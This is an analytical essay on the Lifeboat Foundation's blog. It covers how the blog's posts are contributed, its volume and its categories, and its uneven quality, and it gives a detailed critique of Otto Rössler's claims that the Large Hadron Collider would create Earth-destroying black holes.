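# The Lifeboat Foundation's blog and the quality of what it published

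## What is the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, and who writes it?

Lifeboat News is the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit that aims to help humanity survive threats to its existence. It has run since at least January 2007. Outside contributors post under their own names on subjects from asteroid defence to Bitcoin. Most of their posts now consist of a headline, an excerpt and a link to an article published elsewhere.

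Eric Klien, who ran a web-hosting company, set up the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002. According to his biography on the foundation's *Advisory Board* page, he did so in the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A spokesman, Philippe Van Nedervelde, gave the reasoning in an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation (2007) excerpted on its blog. He said advances in technology were letting ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and 9/11 was only a first taste. Klien sold the hosting company in October 2005 to work on the foundation full time.

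Much of that work consists of programmes such as AsteroidShield, BioShield and SecurityPreserver. The Lifeboat Foundation's home page presents most of them as documents. The NanoShield is a text with a version number (0.90.2.13), and the AsteroidShield entry promises a report that will end with solutions to asteroid impacts. Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, reported in *Lifeboat Foundation can't explain where its crypto donations go* that the foundation had shown no public proof of developing its shields. Protos also reported that the foundation had been on the US tax authority's automatic revocation list since 2020 for failing to file its paperwork, so the word "nonprofit" is not proof of tax-exempt status.

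The foundation's subject is existential risk, meaning a risk that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An essay in the Lifeboat Foundation (2007) archive for January defined it as one that "threatens to exterminate humanity or severely curtail its potential". That definition leaves out permanence. The *existential risk* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, states explicitly that, short of extinction, only a collapse with no recovery counts. A war that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a lesser catastrophe. The 2007 essayist named biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI as the three main sources of existential risk, and thought nuclear proliferation fell just short.

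Pseudoscience also needs a definition, because a blog about rare disasters will carry many untested claims. The word applies when people present a claim as science and keep asserting it without meeting the tests and refutations that science requires. Speculation and mistakes are not pseudoscience. The blog's hardest case of this sort was Otto Rössler's campaign against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

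### From essays to links

Of the ten early blog posts in the Lifeboat Foundation archive from 11 to 23 January 2007, five consist mainly of other people's text: news copy from CNN, United Press International, JTA News and NewsMax, and a piece the writer Nick Szabo wrote in 1993. The rest include the essay on existential risk and some posts in which a contributor pointed to a *New Scientist* article and then said what the foundation should make of it.

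The contributors of 2007 argued with their readers in a way that later ones seldom do. In July a member of the foundation's neuroscience board asked whether a humanity that survived while other species died out would be able to look at itself in the mirror. The posts from that November are odder. One is a long essay, signed "Joseph", in favour of recording everything that everyone does. Another is a spoof news report about a riot of nanotechnologists. A third calls for scientists to study whether nuclear weapons could make the volcano under Yellowstone erupt, so that the park could tighten its security if the answer was yes. The quality varies greatly, but someone wrote each of these posts for the blog.

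The blog published writing of this kind for years. In January 2011, a contributor to the Lifeboat Foundation (2011) blog set out to respond one by one to twenty predictions that the *Observer* newspaper had made for the next 25 years. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the ‘lifeboat’ category* (2013) contains an April 2013 essay predicting a bleak future for Bitcoin. The same archive (Lifeboat Foundation, 2014) has a profile of Google's Amit Singhal, based on an interview at the company's headquarters.

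By the following summer the blog had changed. The Lifeboat Foundation (2015) archive for June includes an item on swimming microrobots that might drill through blocked arteries. It has a picture caption and the words "Read more", where a contributor might previously have added a comment. In October, Rob Chamberlain (2015) opened a post on banks and financial start-ups with the word "Quoted" and a long passage from the source.

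The change therefore seems to fall between October 2014 and June 2015, though this estimate relies on posts from scattered months. The posts from 2013 and 2014 come from a category named after the foundation, where essays would tend to collect, so links may have started crowding the rest of the blog earlier. Original posts continued after the change. A contributor with the byline GPA (2017) wrote about Mark Twain's fascination with gadgets for a series called "Unexpected Futurist", and essays on AI were still appearing in 2024. But original posts had become a small share of the feed, which the foundation said in late 2025 held nearly 150,000 posts.

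### How a post gets onto the blog

In a fundraising appeal from late 2025, the Lifeboat Foundation says that it gives board members and advisors permission to post. This is the closest thing to a posting rule, and the foundation does not mention length, subject, sourcing or review there. Under this open contributor model, the foundation chooses who can post, and contributors decide what to publish.

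People must join one of the foundation's boards before they can post, and the foundation has always admitted members freely. In a blog post, *Lifeboat Foundation* (2006), an academic at Monash University described being invited and feeling humbled by the eminence of the other names. Klien's biography credits him with "assembling the largest collection of the best people he can find". A press release from the Lifeboat Foundation (2011) announced the 1,500th member, when there were 38 sub-boards, and the total now exceeds 3,000. Recruits need not specialise in catastrophe. On a single day in April 2026, the Lifeboat Foundation (2026) news feed announced that a Dallas business lawyer had joined the legal board and the outgoing head of a Hong Kong space academy had joined the space settlement board. Thousands of people can therefore post, and many of them are experts in something, but they may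 not know the subject they are writing about.

A board seat may not be strictly necessary, since the appeal names who may post without ruling anyone else out. Contributors have sometimes mentioned their seats. The neuroscience board member did so in 2007, and a Bitcoin writer with the pen name "Ellery" cited a role on the New Money Systems board in a Lifeboat Foundation post in about 2015. But the newcomers whom the foundation welcomed to the "blog team" in 2025 included Biohacking News, which sounds like a publication. Paying for membership does not appear to give someone the right to post. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Join Us* page offers higher-paying members a place on a discussion forum alongside the advisory board, and does not mention the blog.

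The foundation does not say whether anyone reads posts before they go up, and the archive suggests that often nobody does. In August 2022 Len Rosen (2022) posted a link about droughts and floods. The excerpt begins "He Great Drought", with the first letter missing, and continues with several lines about a four-year-old girl killed in Russia's war on Ukraine, evidently copied from another story on the same web page. In the Lifeboat Foundation (2024) feed, a notice of the novelist Greg Bear's death breaks off at "Consulting Judge for our" and continues the sentence in a new paragraph. A Lifeboat Foundation notice proposed a conference for "polymaths futuristics and visionaries", included a map link to the hotel, and asked readers to help organise it.

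A proofreader would have caught all three errors. An administrator might still screen posts for spam or abuse and let typing errors through. But it is hard to guess what an administrator would reject as off topic, since the blog has carried a physics joke, an item on electricity from cow manure and an invitation to an early Thanksgiving dinner in Austin. The advisory boards do not provide the missing oversight. The mailing list open to all Lifeboat Foundation board members held just 40 conversations in late 2025, most of them announcements of conferences, webinars and members' own publications.

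Each post carries a date, a title, the poster's name and one or more category labels. The blog also has a page for each contributor and each category. Some posts have many labels; the 2013 Bitcoin essay has ten, including ethics and cybercrime. The labels are also a weak guide to content. In 2007, the "existential risks" label covered both a NASA design for deflecting asteroids with nuclear warheads and a short post that began by calling Vladimir Putin "pretty crazy".

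Anyone quoting the blog has to work out who wrote the words, because a post's byline names the person who posted it, who may not be the author. A February 2024 post opens "Here's my latest Opinion piece just out for Newsweek". The piece is by the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan, but the line reads like a social-media announcement that anyone could have pasted in. Another post from that month, on exercise as a treatment for depression, starts with a person's name followed by "Lifeboat Foundation", which looks like the heading of a post in the foundation's Facebook group.

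### The people who post

Michael LaTorra's posts (2024) show how hard it can be to tell who wrote an entry on the blog. Ten posts under his name between May and August 2024 cover psilocybin, a new formula for pi, a nuclear plant in Wyoming and an AI hospital in China. Six of them open with "From the article" or a close variant. Several are in the first person, but the "I" is never clearly LaTorra. One speaker has merged with a chatbot trained on his own writings about Mormon transhumanism, and another has spent twenty years on the economics of ageing populations. LaTorra's contribution is to select the material. He has an eye for long-range questions, and two of the ten posts deal with falling birth rates and cultural decay, which are closer to the foundation's purpose than the subjects of most posts around them.

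Rosen posted about one item a day in the late summer of 2022, mainly on climate, energy and space. Some entries only pass on a news report, such as one comparing what NASA pays Boeing and SpaceX for astronaut seats. Others add a sentence or two of introduction, and a few explain their subject in some depth, such as a post on turbines that would use pressurised carbon dioxide instead of steam. His subjects are more closely related than those of most contributors, but the drought post shows that some of the excerpts were checked very little.

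Dan Kummer's (2025) posts are almost entirely news links. From 21 January to 8 February he posted ten, seven of them about AI, including items on DeepMind's geometry system, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Titans architecture. The only line that looks like his own is a forecast of artificial superintelligence "by 2029 or sooner", placed above a report on predictions by the head of the AI company Anthropic. A contributor to the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) blog that March posted in much the same way, sharing a video of parcel-sorting robots with the remark "Economic Singularity approaches".

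Philip Raymond (2020) has posted both links to other sites and commentary of his own. One entry from January 2020, on swarm intelligence, amounts to a photograph and a link to *Forbes*. Two weeks earlier, he argued that the "Internet of Things", the network of connected household and industrial devices, would not take off until it had decentralised, long-range access.

Joseph Barney (2024) is the most candid of the group. In May 2024 he shared an article under the headline "Dozens of stars show signs of hosting advanced alien civilisations", but his text below it was more cautious. He told readers that he did not subscribe to the publication and was relying on the short summary. He sensibly added that the finding was not fully verifiable and might have a simpler explanation.

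Henrique Jorge wrote the most substantial original posts of recent years. He created ETER9, a social network on which software "counterparts" act for users who are away, ill or dead. His essays from 2022 to 2024 are his own work, but he first wrote them as columns for Portuguese websites. In one, on the future of work, he advises constant retraining and mentions ETER9 repeatedly. In another, he wanders from Babbage and Lovelace to a universe that teaches itself, and entertains the idea that AI existed in full in some forgotten past. Such self-promotion is fairly common on the blog. For example, one contributor urged readers to "save yourself and humanity" by supporting a conference on collective superintelligence (Lifeboat Foundation, 2021).

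There is less evidence of who wrote the blog's early posts. Brian Wang, a technology writer, appears to have written a November 2007 post about a volunteer network for disasters, since it credits the idea to "my brother, Alvin Wang". In April 2026 the foundation's news feed was still advertising an article by "our Brian Wang". That feed is also titled "Lifeboat News", but it is separate from the blog and lists board appointments and members' outside work.

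The foundation uses the same "our" for everyone on its boards, which makes the blog's contributors seem more eminent than the list of active ones. It counts five Nobel laureates among its members, two of whom, Daniel Kahneman and Clive Granger, are now on a memorial board. In its 2011 press release, the foundation names Ray Kurzweil, Eric Maskin and Wole Soyinka near the top and later says that board members have "fueled our blog", without naming any who did. Board members may post but don't have to. Some well-known members have written for the foundation outside the blog, including the astronomer Martin Rees and the novelist David Brin, who both have pieces among its special reports. Others have appeared on the blog through someone else's post. In May 2024, for example, LaTorra posted an excerpt from an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, whom the foundation also calls its own.

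## How much does the blog publish, and what is in it?

By April 2026 the blog held more than 150,000 posts and was growing by about 60 a day. Both figures are estimates from its page numbers.

The Lifeboat Foundation's blog had about 119,700 posts in November 2024 and was adding about 59 a day. These estimates come from its archive, which shows ten posts to a page, newest first. On 12 November 2024, page 11972 contained the oldest known posts, from 11 to 23 January 2007. By 3 January 2025, page 12277 contained posts from May to August 2007. The difference is 305 pages, or 3,050 posts in 52 days. The true rate was slightly higher, because the January 2007 posts must by then have been a few pages past 12277.

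Two archive pages recorded 13 days apart in November 2024 give a better estimate of how often the blog publishes. On 25 November, the oldest post on page 12050 of the Lifeboat Foundation (2007) archive was from 30 January 2007. The newest post on the page recorded earlier, page 11972, was from a week before that. If few or no posts lie between those two, the posts on page 11972 had moved to about page 12051 by 25 November. New posts had therefore pushed them back 79 pages in 13 days, which at ten posts a page is about 61 posts a day. The position of some 2008 posts in the Lifeboat Foundation archive in April 2026 implies that the pace had hardly changed since.

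This fits the Lifeboat Foundation's own figure of nearly 150,000 posts in late 2025, since counting forward from that January at 60 a day gives about 143,000. The pace is fairly new. In 2007 the blog took three months, from mid-May to mid-August, to publish ten posts, which now takes about four hours.

Post ID numbers overstate how many posts the blog has published. A post from October 2024 is numbered 197330, but the blog held only about 118,000 posts at the time. WordPress, the software behind the blog, also assigns numbers to things that are not posts, such as saved revisions. In the record for the Lifeboat Foundation's *Gravity Modification* (2013), the post is number 6554 and one of its later revisions is number 70144. In January 2013, ten posts spanned 82 numbers.

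The post IDs still set an upper limit on the number of posts. A post dated 30 June in the Lifeboat Foundation's *June 2012* (2012) archive has the ID 4264, so the blog had published at most 4,264 posts by then. By late June 2014 the limit was 11,637. More than nine-tenths of the archive is therefore newer than late June 2014, and the blog's best-known controversies come from a very small part of it.

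### What the categories show

The blog has far more posts on particle physics than on existential risk. In late May 2026, page 803 of the "particle physics" category held *The Cosmic-Rays-versus-White-Dwarfs Safety Argument* and other posts from June and July 2012. Two weeks later, *Consideration for Sub-Millisecond Pulsars (or the Lack Thereof)*, from about May 2012, was on page 149 of "existential risks". So contributors had used the "particle physics" label about 8,000 times since the middle of 2012 and the "existential risks" label about 1,500 times. The blog publishes 60 posts a day, and its posts on existential risk average roughly two a week.

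The existential-risk category has about 1,700 posts, or 1% of the archive, judging by where the Lifeboat Foundation's *SRA Proposal Accepted*, a notice from August 2008, appears in it. The "futurism" category is much bigger, with about 14,600 posts in February 2026, based on the position of the foundation's 2008 essay *Safeguarding Humanity*. The foundation's *Archive for the ‘futurism’ category* (2007) ran to at least 1,234 pages in January 2025, so the category has been gaining five or six posts a day.

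These numbers cannot be added up into shares of the blog, because one post can have many labels. The labels also don't reliably identify posts about serious risks. "Risks Not Worth Worrying About", an August 2007 essay on how to choose between existential risks, is labeled "defense", "futurism" and "lifeboat" in the Lifeboat Foundation archive, but not "existential risks". The particle physics page from the summer of 2012 includes a post about a laughing gorilla, and nine of the ten posts on the existential-risk page from that year concern the collider.

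The January archive (Lifeboat Foundation, 2008) has a particularly clear mismatch between labels and content. One contributor reported a paper by Jason Matheny, a member of the foundation's scientific board, who estimated that protecting humanity from a large asteroid would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved. That post lacks the existential-risk label, but a post from eleven days later has it. Its author warned that an asteroid called 2007 TU24 might cause "potentially catastrophic changes" to the weather and the tectonic plates as it passed. The asteroid was a few hundred metres across and was going to stay further away than the Moon, and it had far too little mass to move a continent from that distance.

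Contributors may well have left the label off many relevant posts. But even if the true number were three times as high, existential risk would make up only about 3% of the blog.

### Three samples

The table sorts posts from three periods by type. The first column covers six posts from November 2007, and the second covers the ten posts dated 1 to 27 January 2013. The third covers the seven first posts by new contributors in 2025, as listed in the foundation's appeal. These seven were assigned to types based on their titles.

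| Type of post | November 2007 | January 2013 | First posts of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General science and technology news | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Speculative futurism | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Promotion | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Politics | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fringe science | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Satire | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 7 |

The 2025 newcomers mostly posted about ageing and health, with titles such as "Free Radicals Extend Lifespan?", and Dan Kummer's ten posts from the same winter were nearly all news links. Neither set includes the fringe science that made up much of the blog in 2013. The shift away from it is fairly clear, although twenty-three posts are too few for percentages and people may take more care over a first post than over their fiftieth.

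Some of the table's classifications are debatable. For example, the one political post of 2025 argues for how America should return to the Moon and could equally count as futurism. Political posts were more common at the start. Half the posts in the Lifeboat Foundation archive for early February 2007 concern Iran, missile defence or the spread of nuclear material.

### Risk analysis, good and bad

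"Risks Not Worth Worrying About," one of the better early essays, starts from the dozens of existential risks already described, many of them in a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its author argued that because the Lifeboat Foundation had little money and few working hours, it should work where it could do the most good, even if that meant ignoring some risks completely. The author also called people's preference for reducing a risk to zero a bias and a poor way to spend a limited budget. Another essay from the same month made the case for giving the field hundreds of millions of dollars, as climate research received.

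The August 2008 notice was more ambitious. Its author planned to tell the Society for Risk Analysis how to calculate the probability of any global risk using Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has happened *s* times in *n* years, its chance of happening next year is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A disaster that has not occurred in 60 years therefore has a 1 in 62 chance, while any technology with no history has a 1 in 2 chance. The author concluded that technologies nobody had yet developed might be the greater challenge, but that may be largely because the rule gives high probabilities to anything new.

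The November 2007 note on Yellowstone in the Lifeboat Foundation archive starts well. Its author reported that the ground above the volcano had risen nine inches in three years, and acknowledged that such ground often rises and falls without an eruption. The author then proposed studying whether nuclear weapons could set the volcano off, but did not consider that publishing a positive result would tell terrorists where to put a bomb.

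In 2008, another contributor to the Lifeboat Foundation's blog wrote about Russian research on global risks, including a claim that Jupiter's moon Callisto might soon explode and shower the Earth with comets. He admitted that he could not vouch for the ideas and wanted other scientists to check them. He had also warned the claim's author that a space mission sent to investigate might trigger the explosion by drilling into the ice. He reasoned carefully about a very doubtful premise, and a reader would need to know some planetary science to separate the two.

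### Promotion, jokes and bombs in space

Three of the six posts from November 2007 are promotional. One announces a free conference in the virtual world Second Life, one asks Facebook users to fund the NanoShield, and one recommends a start-up for disaster volunteers. The spoof, which came from the same small community, is written as an Associated Press report in which scientists discover that there is nothing below one nanometre, and nanotechnology enthusiasts burn copies of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. To get the joke, readers had to know who Kurzweil and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler were, and most of them probably did.

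Later promotion was cruder. Agostini (2014), in *Lifeboat Foundation Worldwide Ambassador White Swan Update and Published Amazon Author*, put his own title and the address of his Amazon page in the headline. The post's web address ends in 17, which WordPress adds when a title is already in use, so he had probably used the headline many times before. Much of the Lifeboat Foundation's promotion now goes into its separate news feed, *Lifeboat News* (2026), which listed 15 items in three days in spring 2026: 11 pieces of members' writing, two appointments and two events. Some of that writing, such as Roman Yampolskiy's book on whether people can control AI, is closer to the foundation's mission than most of the blog.

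The three futurist posts of January 2013 appear to be by one man, Gary Church, who wanted to explore the outer solar system in ships propelled by nuclear bombs. He began the first with a study in which University of Rochester researchers linked cosmic radiation to brain changes associated with Alzheimer's disease, but he did not mention that the subjects were mice. He then argued that astronauts would need a water shield at least 14 feet thick, that a ship that heavy would need bombs to move it, and that it would have to leave from the Moon to keep the explosions away from the Earth. Each step has some logic, but he presented the whole as the only possible design. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *January 2013* (2013) archive, he also wrote that another site had banned him and that only two others would still publish his opinions, and a blog that lets contributors post freely will attract some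 people in that position.

The best post of the month was probably *Activelink Power Loader Gives HAL Some Competition, but Who's Going to Fukushima*. Its author compared two Japanese robotic suits that might help workers clean up the damaged nuclear plant, listed his sources, and noted that the leading suit had not improved much in eight years. He called one of his generalisations "probably anecdotal, but probably right". He had written the piece for his own website and copied it to the blog.

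### The gravity modification posts

Otto Rössler wrote two of the four fringe posts from January 2013, and in one he announced a new branch of physics called cryodynamics. Benjamin T. Solomon wrote the other two, which promoted his book *An Introduction to Gravity Modification*. Solomon believed engineers could learn to control gravity and use it for interstellar travel. He relied heavily on Eugene Podkletnov, a Russian engineer who reported in the 1990s that objects weighed slightly less above a spinning superconducting disc.

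The subject is not absurd in itself. Marc Millis, who once ran NASA's Breakthrough Propulsion Physics project, discussed his own work in a BBC programme on controlling gravity. Solomon's writing on it should be judged by how he handled the evidence.

In "Gravity Modification – What Went Wrong?", Solomon reviewed two failed attempts to repeat Podkletnov's experiment and concluded that "a null result is not a disproof." A team led by C. Woods spun a disc at the required 5,000 revolutions per minute but had trouble making one with the right two layers. George Hathaway's team reached only 400 to 800 revolutions per minute, and Solomon argued that any effect at that speed would have been smaller than the 0.5 milligrams the team could reliably detect. He said a third group broke up before it had built its discs.

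Solomon was partly right, since Woods and his colleagues wrote that their tests had not met the conditions for a gravity effect. Their tests therefore could not refute Podkletnov's claim, which still had no independent confirmation. Solomon wrote as though the failed replications reflected only on the people who attempted them.

He did so more openly four days later in "Gravity Modification – What Is The Record?", where he criticised Hathaway for failing to reproduce the effect even while in contact with Podkletnov. In the earlier post, he had given technical reasons for the same failure and said that nobody in the United States could repeat the experiment.

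Most of the second post is an attack on rival groups that hoped to reach the stars. Solomon mocked two physicists, Richard Obousy and Eric Davis, for suggesting that a craft might travel at 10³² times the speed of light, and replied that nothing with mass can travel faster than light. That limit applies to objects moving through space. Obousy was working on warp drives, which would stretch and shrink space itself, so Solomon's objection doesn't apply to them, though several good ones do. Solomon also suggested, without any calculation, that a heavy radiation shield might raise the cost of a starship from 3.4 times the world's annual output to 34 or 340 times.

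Unlike people who avoid tests altogether, Solomon urged the US National Science Foundation to pay for new tests of Podkletnov's claim, in a piece first published by the Huffington Post and repeated in the Lifeboat Foundation archive. But he was already looking for customers. In a 2013 post labelled "education", he told Lifeboat Foundation readers that he expected more than 100 aerospace companies at a conference, and that many would then set up gravity programmes.

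### What the link posts add

The link posts mostly draw on respectable sources. In early 2007 contributors took their news from CNN, Reuters, the BBC and the *Guardian*, and an August 2024 post about a new formula for pi covers work published in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal. Some sources are weaker. Philip Raymond's January 2020 post on swarm intelligence links to the Forbes Technology Council, where executives who pay for membership publish articles. Early contributors also relied on PhysOrg and ScienceDaily, which often reprint universities' press releases.

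Contributors usually add very little of their own. One post from January 2013 consists of the headline "NASA AND EUROPEANS UNITING TO BUILD SPACESHIP!" and a link to Yahoo News. In the Lifeboat Foundation feed, Len Rosen's item on astronaut seats has a one-sentence summary above the news report. The summary is accurate and saves the reader time.

The best of the early link posts did more than share a link. In January 2008 a contributor posted a ScienceDaily report about a universal flu vaccine and explained that it might work because it targets a part of the virus that does not keep mutating. The contributor also warned that the vaccine had passed only the first phase of trials.

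Sometimes the contributor's addition made the post worse. In February 2007 someone posted an excerpt from a *Guardian* article under the headline "U.S. to Attack Iran This Year?". According to the article, the Pentagon would be able to strike that spring, but any attack was more likely the following year, as the excerpt itself showed.

Even an article from a good outlet can mislead readers about existential risk, the foundation's own subject. The Lifeboat Foundation's post *We Need a Far Better Plan for Dealing With Existential Threat* excerpts a *Newsweek* piece in which Zoltan Istvan describes COVID as one of many existential risks. COVID never came close to being one, and whoever posted the excerpt did not point this out.

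## How did the blog handle the claim that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth?

The Lifeboat Foundation's blog published Otto Rössler's warnings about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) for more than four years. Tom Kerwick, who administered the site, debated him in the comments, put disclaimers on some of his posts and took others down. Rössler kept his right to post and still posted several times a month in early 2015.

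Rössler is a chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen in Germany, known for the Rössler attractor, a set of three short equations with chaotic solutions. His claims about the LHC concern general relativity and particle physics, which are different subjects.

### Rössler's argument

On 30 January 2011, Rössler addressed his *Summary of My Scientific Results on the LHC-Induced Danger to the Planet* (2011) to a German prosecutor, two German courts, an international court and the UN Security Council. It starts from the possibility, allowed by some theories, that the LHC's collisions create microscopic black holes. Rössler claimed that these black holes never evaporate, so they can only grow, and that they have no electric charge, so CERN's detectors would miss them. Most would fly out through the Earth, but those slower than about 11 km per second would stay inside. Each of these would become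 a "miniquasar" that feeds on the surrounding matter and grows exponentially. Within a few years the planet would be a black hole 2 cm across, which is about the right size for a black hole with the Earth's mass.

Most of this depends on what Rössler called the Telemach theorem, named after the symbols T, L, M and Ch for time, length, mass and charge. Einstein realised in 1907 that clocks tick more slowly lower down in a gravitational field, an effect that satellite navigation has to correct for. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Telemach Makes Black Holes dangerous*, Rössler argued that length, mass and charge must change by the same factor as time, with lengths growing and masses and charges shrinking. To a distant observer, a clock at the edge of a black hole stops. Rössler inferred that any charge there must vanish and that the edge must be infinitely far away, so nothing can get in or out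 in a finite time.

He admitted that this would overturn the conservation of charge, a law two centuries old. In standard theory, a charge that sinks towards a black hole keeps its electric field, and a distant observer could still measure it. A reader named Tim Tyler also objected, under the 2011 post, that an object that absorbs matter and never releases any seemed suspicious because the laws of physics are symmetric in time. Rössler replied that light takes an infinite time to come out from the edge of a black hole. That does not rule out evaporation, because the escaping radiation forms outside the edge.

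Rössler often changed his estimates of the danger. In January 2011 he put the chance that the LHC would make black holes at about 10 percent. After the Fukushima accident that March, in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Short Speech to the World*, he gave an 8 percent chance that the planet would be destroyed. In spring 2012 he put the chance that the LHC would make black holes at 6 percent.

He explained the last figure in a comment. The smallest black hole in ordinary theory weighs about 0.02 milligrams, far more than the LHC could produce. Rössler thought Telemach made lighter ones likely, but nobody knew how light. He counted 17 powers of ten in the energy range where the lightest might lie and gave each the same probability. He reckoned that the LHC had opened up one of them, which gave a probability of one in 17, or about 6 percent.

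The count is imprecise, since the two masses he quotes are only about 14 powers of ten apart. The bigger problem is that he had no evidence for the equal probabilities. The blog's 2008 post on Laplace's rule had a similar weakness.

### The case for safety

Johnson (2009) described scientists who hoped to see the traces of a mini black hole as it evaporated. They expected it to evaporate because of Hawking radiation, the energy that quantum theory predicts black holes give off. Smaller black holes radiate faster, and Koberlein (2015) explained that one made at the LHC would evaporate before it could capture anything.

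But nobody has observed Hawking radiation, so a careful safety case cannot rest on it alone. CERN's second argument is that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, already strike the Earth and other bodies with more energy than the LHC can reach. According to CERN, "Whatever the LHC will do, Nature has already done many times over."

Rössler reasonably objected that a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and would pass through the Earth. The LHC's two beams meet head on, so a few of the products could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays therefore does not prove that uncharged black holes made at the LHC would be harmless.

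The white-dwarf argument fills this gap. A white dwarf is the collapsed remnant of a star, with roughly the Sun's mass in the Earth's volume. It is dense enough to stop black holes that would pass through a planet. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, they would already have destroyed the old white dwarfs that astronomers can see.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano worked this out in detail in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They assumed for the sake of argument that black holes do not evaporate, then calculated how fast they would grow under various theories of gravity. Under some theories, a black hole inside the Earth would have no noticeable effect before the Sun died. Under the others, it would grow faster, but such black holes would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are denser than the Earth, long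 ago. They concluded that there was no significant risk in either case.

Their analysis makes much of Telemach irrelevant. Even if Rössler was right that black holes never evaporate, he still had to show that they could grow quickly inside the Earth without destroying the stars.

Physicists also answered Rössler directly. In 2008 Hermann Nicolai, a director of the Albert Einstein Institute near Potsdam, reviewed his work and found basic misunderstandings of general relativity. Nicolai and his colleague Domenico Giulini concluded that the argument was invalid and inconsistent, and had no logical connection to the physics of the LHC. In late 2011, on the same page as the Lifeboat Foundation's *An Answer to Robin McKie and “zint”*, Rössler named Nicolai and the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft as competent critics who "fell silent long ago". He treated their silence as a concession, though they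 may have had nothing to add.

Others dismissed the danger without addressing him. Skeptic quoted the Nobel laureate Vitaly Ginzburg, who called the idea of dangerous black holes at the LHC "rubbish". Scientific American's *Worries about LHC black hole resurface* reported a more useful response, a paper in which Roberto Casadio and his co-authors argued against the scenario of a black hole swallowing the Earth.

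The LHC has since operated well above the energies that alarmed Rössler. In June 2015 it began regular collisions at nearly double its earlier energy, and Asymptotia's *Earth Not Swallowed!* (2015) noted that the planet was still there. The energy rose slightly again in 2022.

One uneventful year is weak evidence against an estimated risk of 6 percent. But in July 2012 Rössler put the risk to the planet at about 4 percent and said that doubling the data would double it. The LHC has collected more than thirty times as much data since then, so by that rule the Earth's destruction should now be certain. He usually allowed five years for it to happen, and that period ended long ago for the early collisions.

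### The debate under the 2012 post

Rössler addressed the white-dwarf argument in March 2012, in the Lifeboat Foundation blog post *Let me also Say a Good Word about CERN’s Homegrown Old “Safety Report”*. He accepted that the survival of white dwarfs limits how dangerous a black hole can be. He estimated that a slow black hole would need about three years, circling inside the Earth 30,000 times at an hour each, to meet as many particles as a fast one meets while crossing a white dwarf. He then divided by "perhaps" 1,000, because a slow black hole spends longer inside each particle, and multiplied by "perhaps" 100 as a safety margin, with no calculation to support either factor. This gave a delay of several months before rapid growth began, and at least five years before the end of the Earth.

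The post drew 142 comments. Kerwick, who has engineering degrees and had written a paper of his own on the LHC's safety, replied with Sirius B, a white dwarf that orbits the bright star Sirius. He took it to be 100,000 times as dense as the Earth. A black hole trapped inside would move at about 5,000 km per second, against 10 km per second for one trapped in the Earth. It would therefore meet matter faster by a factor of

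100,000 × 5,000 / 10 = 50 million.

Sirius B is about 120 million years old. Kerwick allowed 20 million years for it to capture its first black hole, which left 100 million years for the black hole to feed. Since the star is still there, he concluded that a black hole in the Earth would need at least 100 million × 50 million years, or 5 × 10¹⁵ years, to become a concern. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

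Kerwick's calculation is rough because it counts speed only as an advantage, when a fast black hole may swallow less of the matter it passes. Rössler made this point later in 2012, comparing slow black holes to slow neutrons, which split atoms most easily. Without the speed factor, Kerwick's method still gives 10¹³ years, but the figure could be lower if slow black holes swallow matter easily enough. This is a good reason to prefer the detailed calculation by Giddings and Mangano.

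Kerwick also stated the assumption that everything else depended on, which was that Sirius B would slow a black hole enough to capture it. Rössler denied this, saying that fast black holes must pass through white dwarfs without stopping, and that "we all 'know'" this because the stars are still there.

That reply is circular. White dwarfs would also survive if cosmic rays made no black holes, or if the black holes grew too slowly to matter. Rössler could favor his own explanation only by assuming that dangerous black holes exist, which was the point in dispute. Kerwick told him they should try to determine whether there was a risk, without setting out to prove or disprove one.

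Kerwick also noticed an inconsistency. Rössler had a separate theory for why neutron stars survive, in which black holes get stuck in the crust, sink into a frictionless core and stop growing there. If a neutron star can stop a fast black hole, Rössler needed a calculation to show that a white dwarf cannot, but he never gave one.

Rössler did agree that proof of capture would rule out the black holes he feared, and he asked Kerwick to provide it. Kerwick referred him to the sections where Giddings and Mangano calculate how white dwarfs stop black holes. Rössler answered that the two were "fraudulent scientists" whose work nobody should study without a compelling reason. When Kerwick gave him page numbers, he objected that the calculation used an unproven version of string theory, and later called the formulas "witchcraft".

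The objection has some merit, because Giddings and Mangano did rely on speculative theories with extra dimensions. But the LHC could make black holes only if something like those theories were true, because its collisions are far too weak to do so under ordinary gravity.

An anonymous commenter, "eq", repeatedly asked for the exact equation that was wrong, mixing the request with insults such as "crackpot". Rössler mostly responded to the insults and the anonymity. When pressed on his claim that Giddings and Mangano assumed linear growth, he conceded that they had not and said he had meant that the growth they described was slow compared with his own exponential law. He offered no equation for that law in the thread.

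Kerwick even suggested a better objection. He used the ordinary formula to calculate that a black hole made at the LHC would have a radius of about 5 × 10⁻⁵¹ metres, far smaller than CERN's safety group had assumed. A black hole that small might well pass through a white dwarf. But it would also hardly ever absorb anything inside the Earth, so the suggestion does not support Rössler's conclusion.

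Kerwick did not accept every part of the official case either. In a post on the Lifeboat Foundation blog that spring, he wondered why astronomers find no neutron stars spinning faster than about once every 1.5 milliseconds. He suggested that such stars might have magnetic fields too weak to keep cosmic rays out, and that black holes might have destroyed them. He still thought white dwarfs showed that the Earth was safe.

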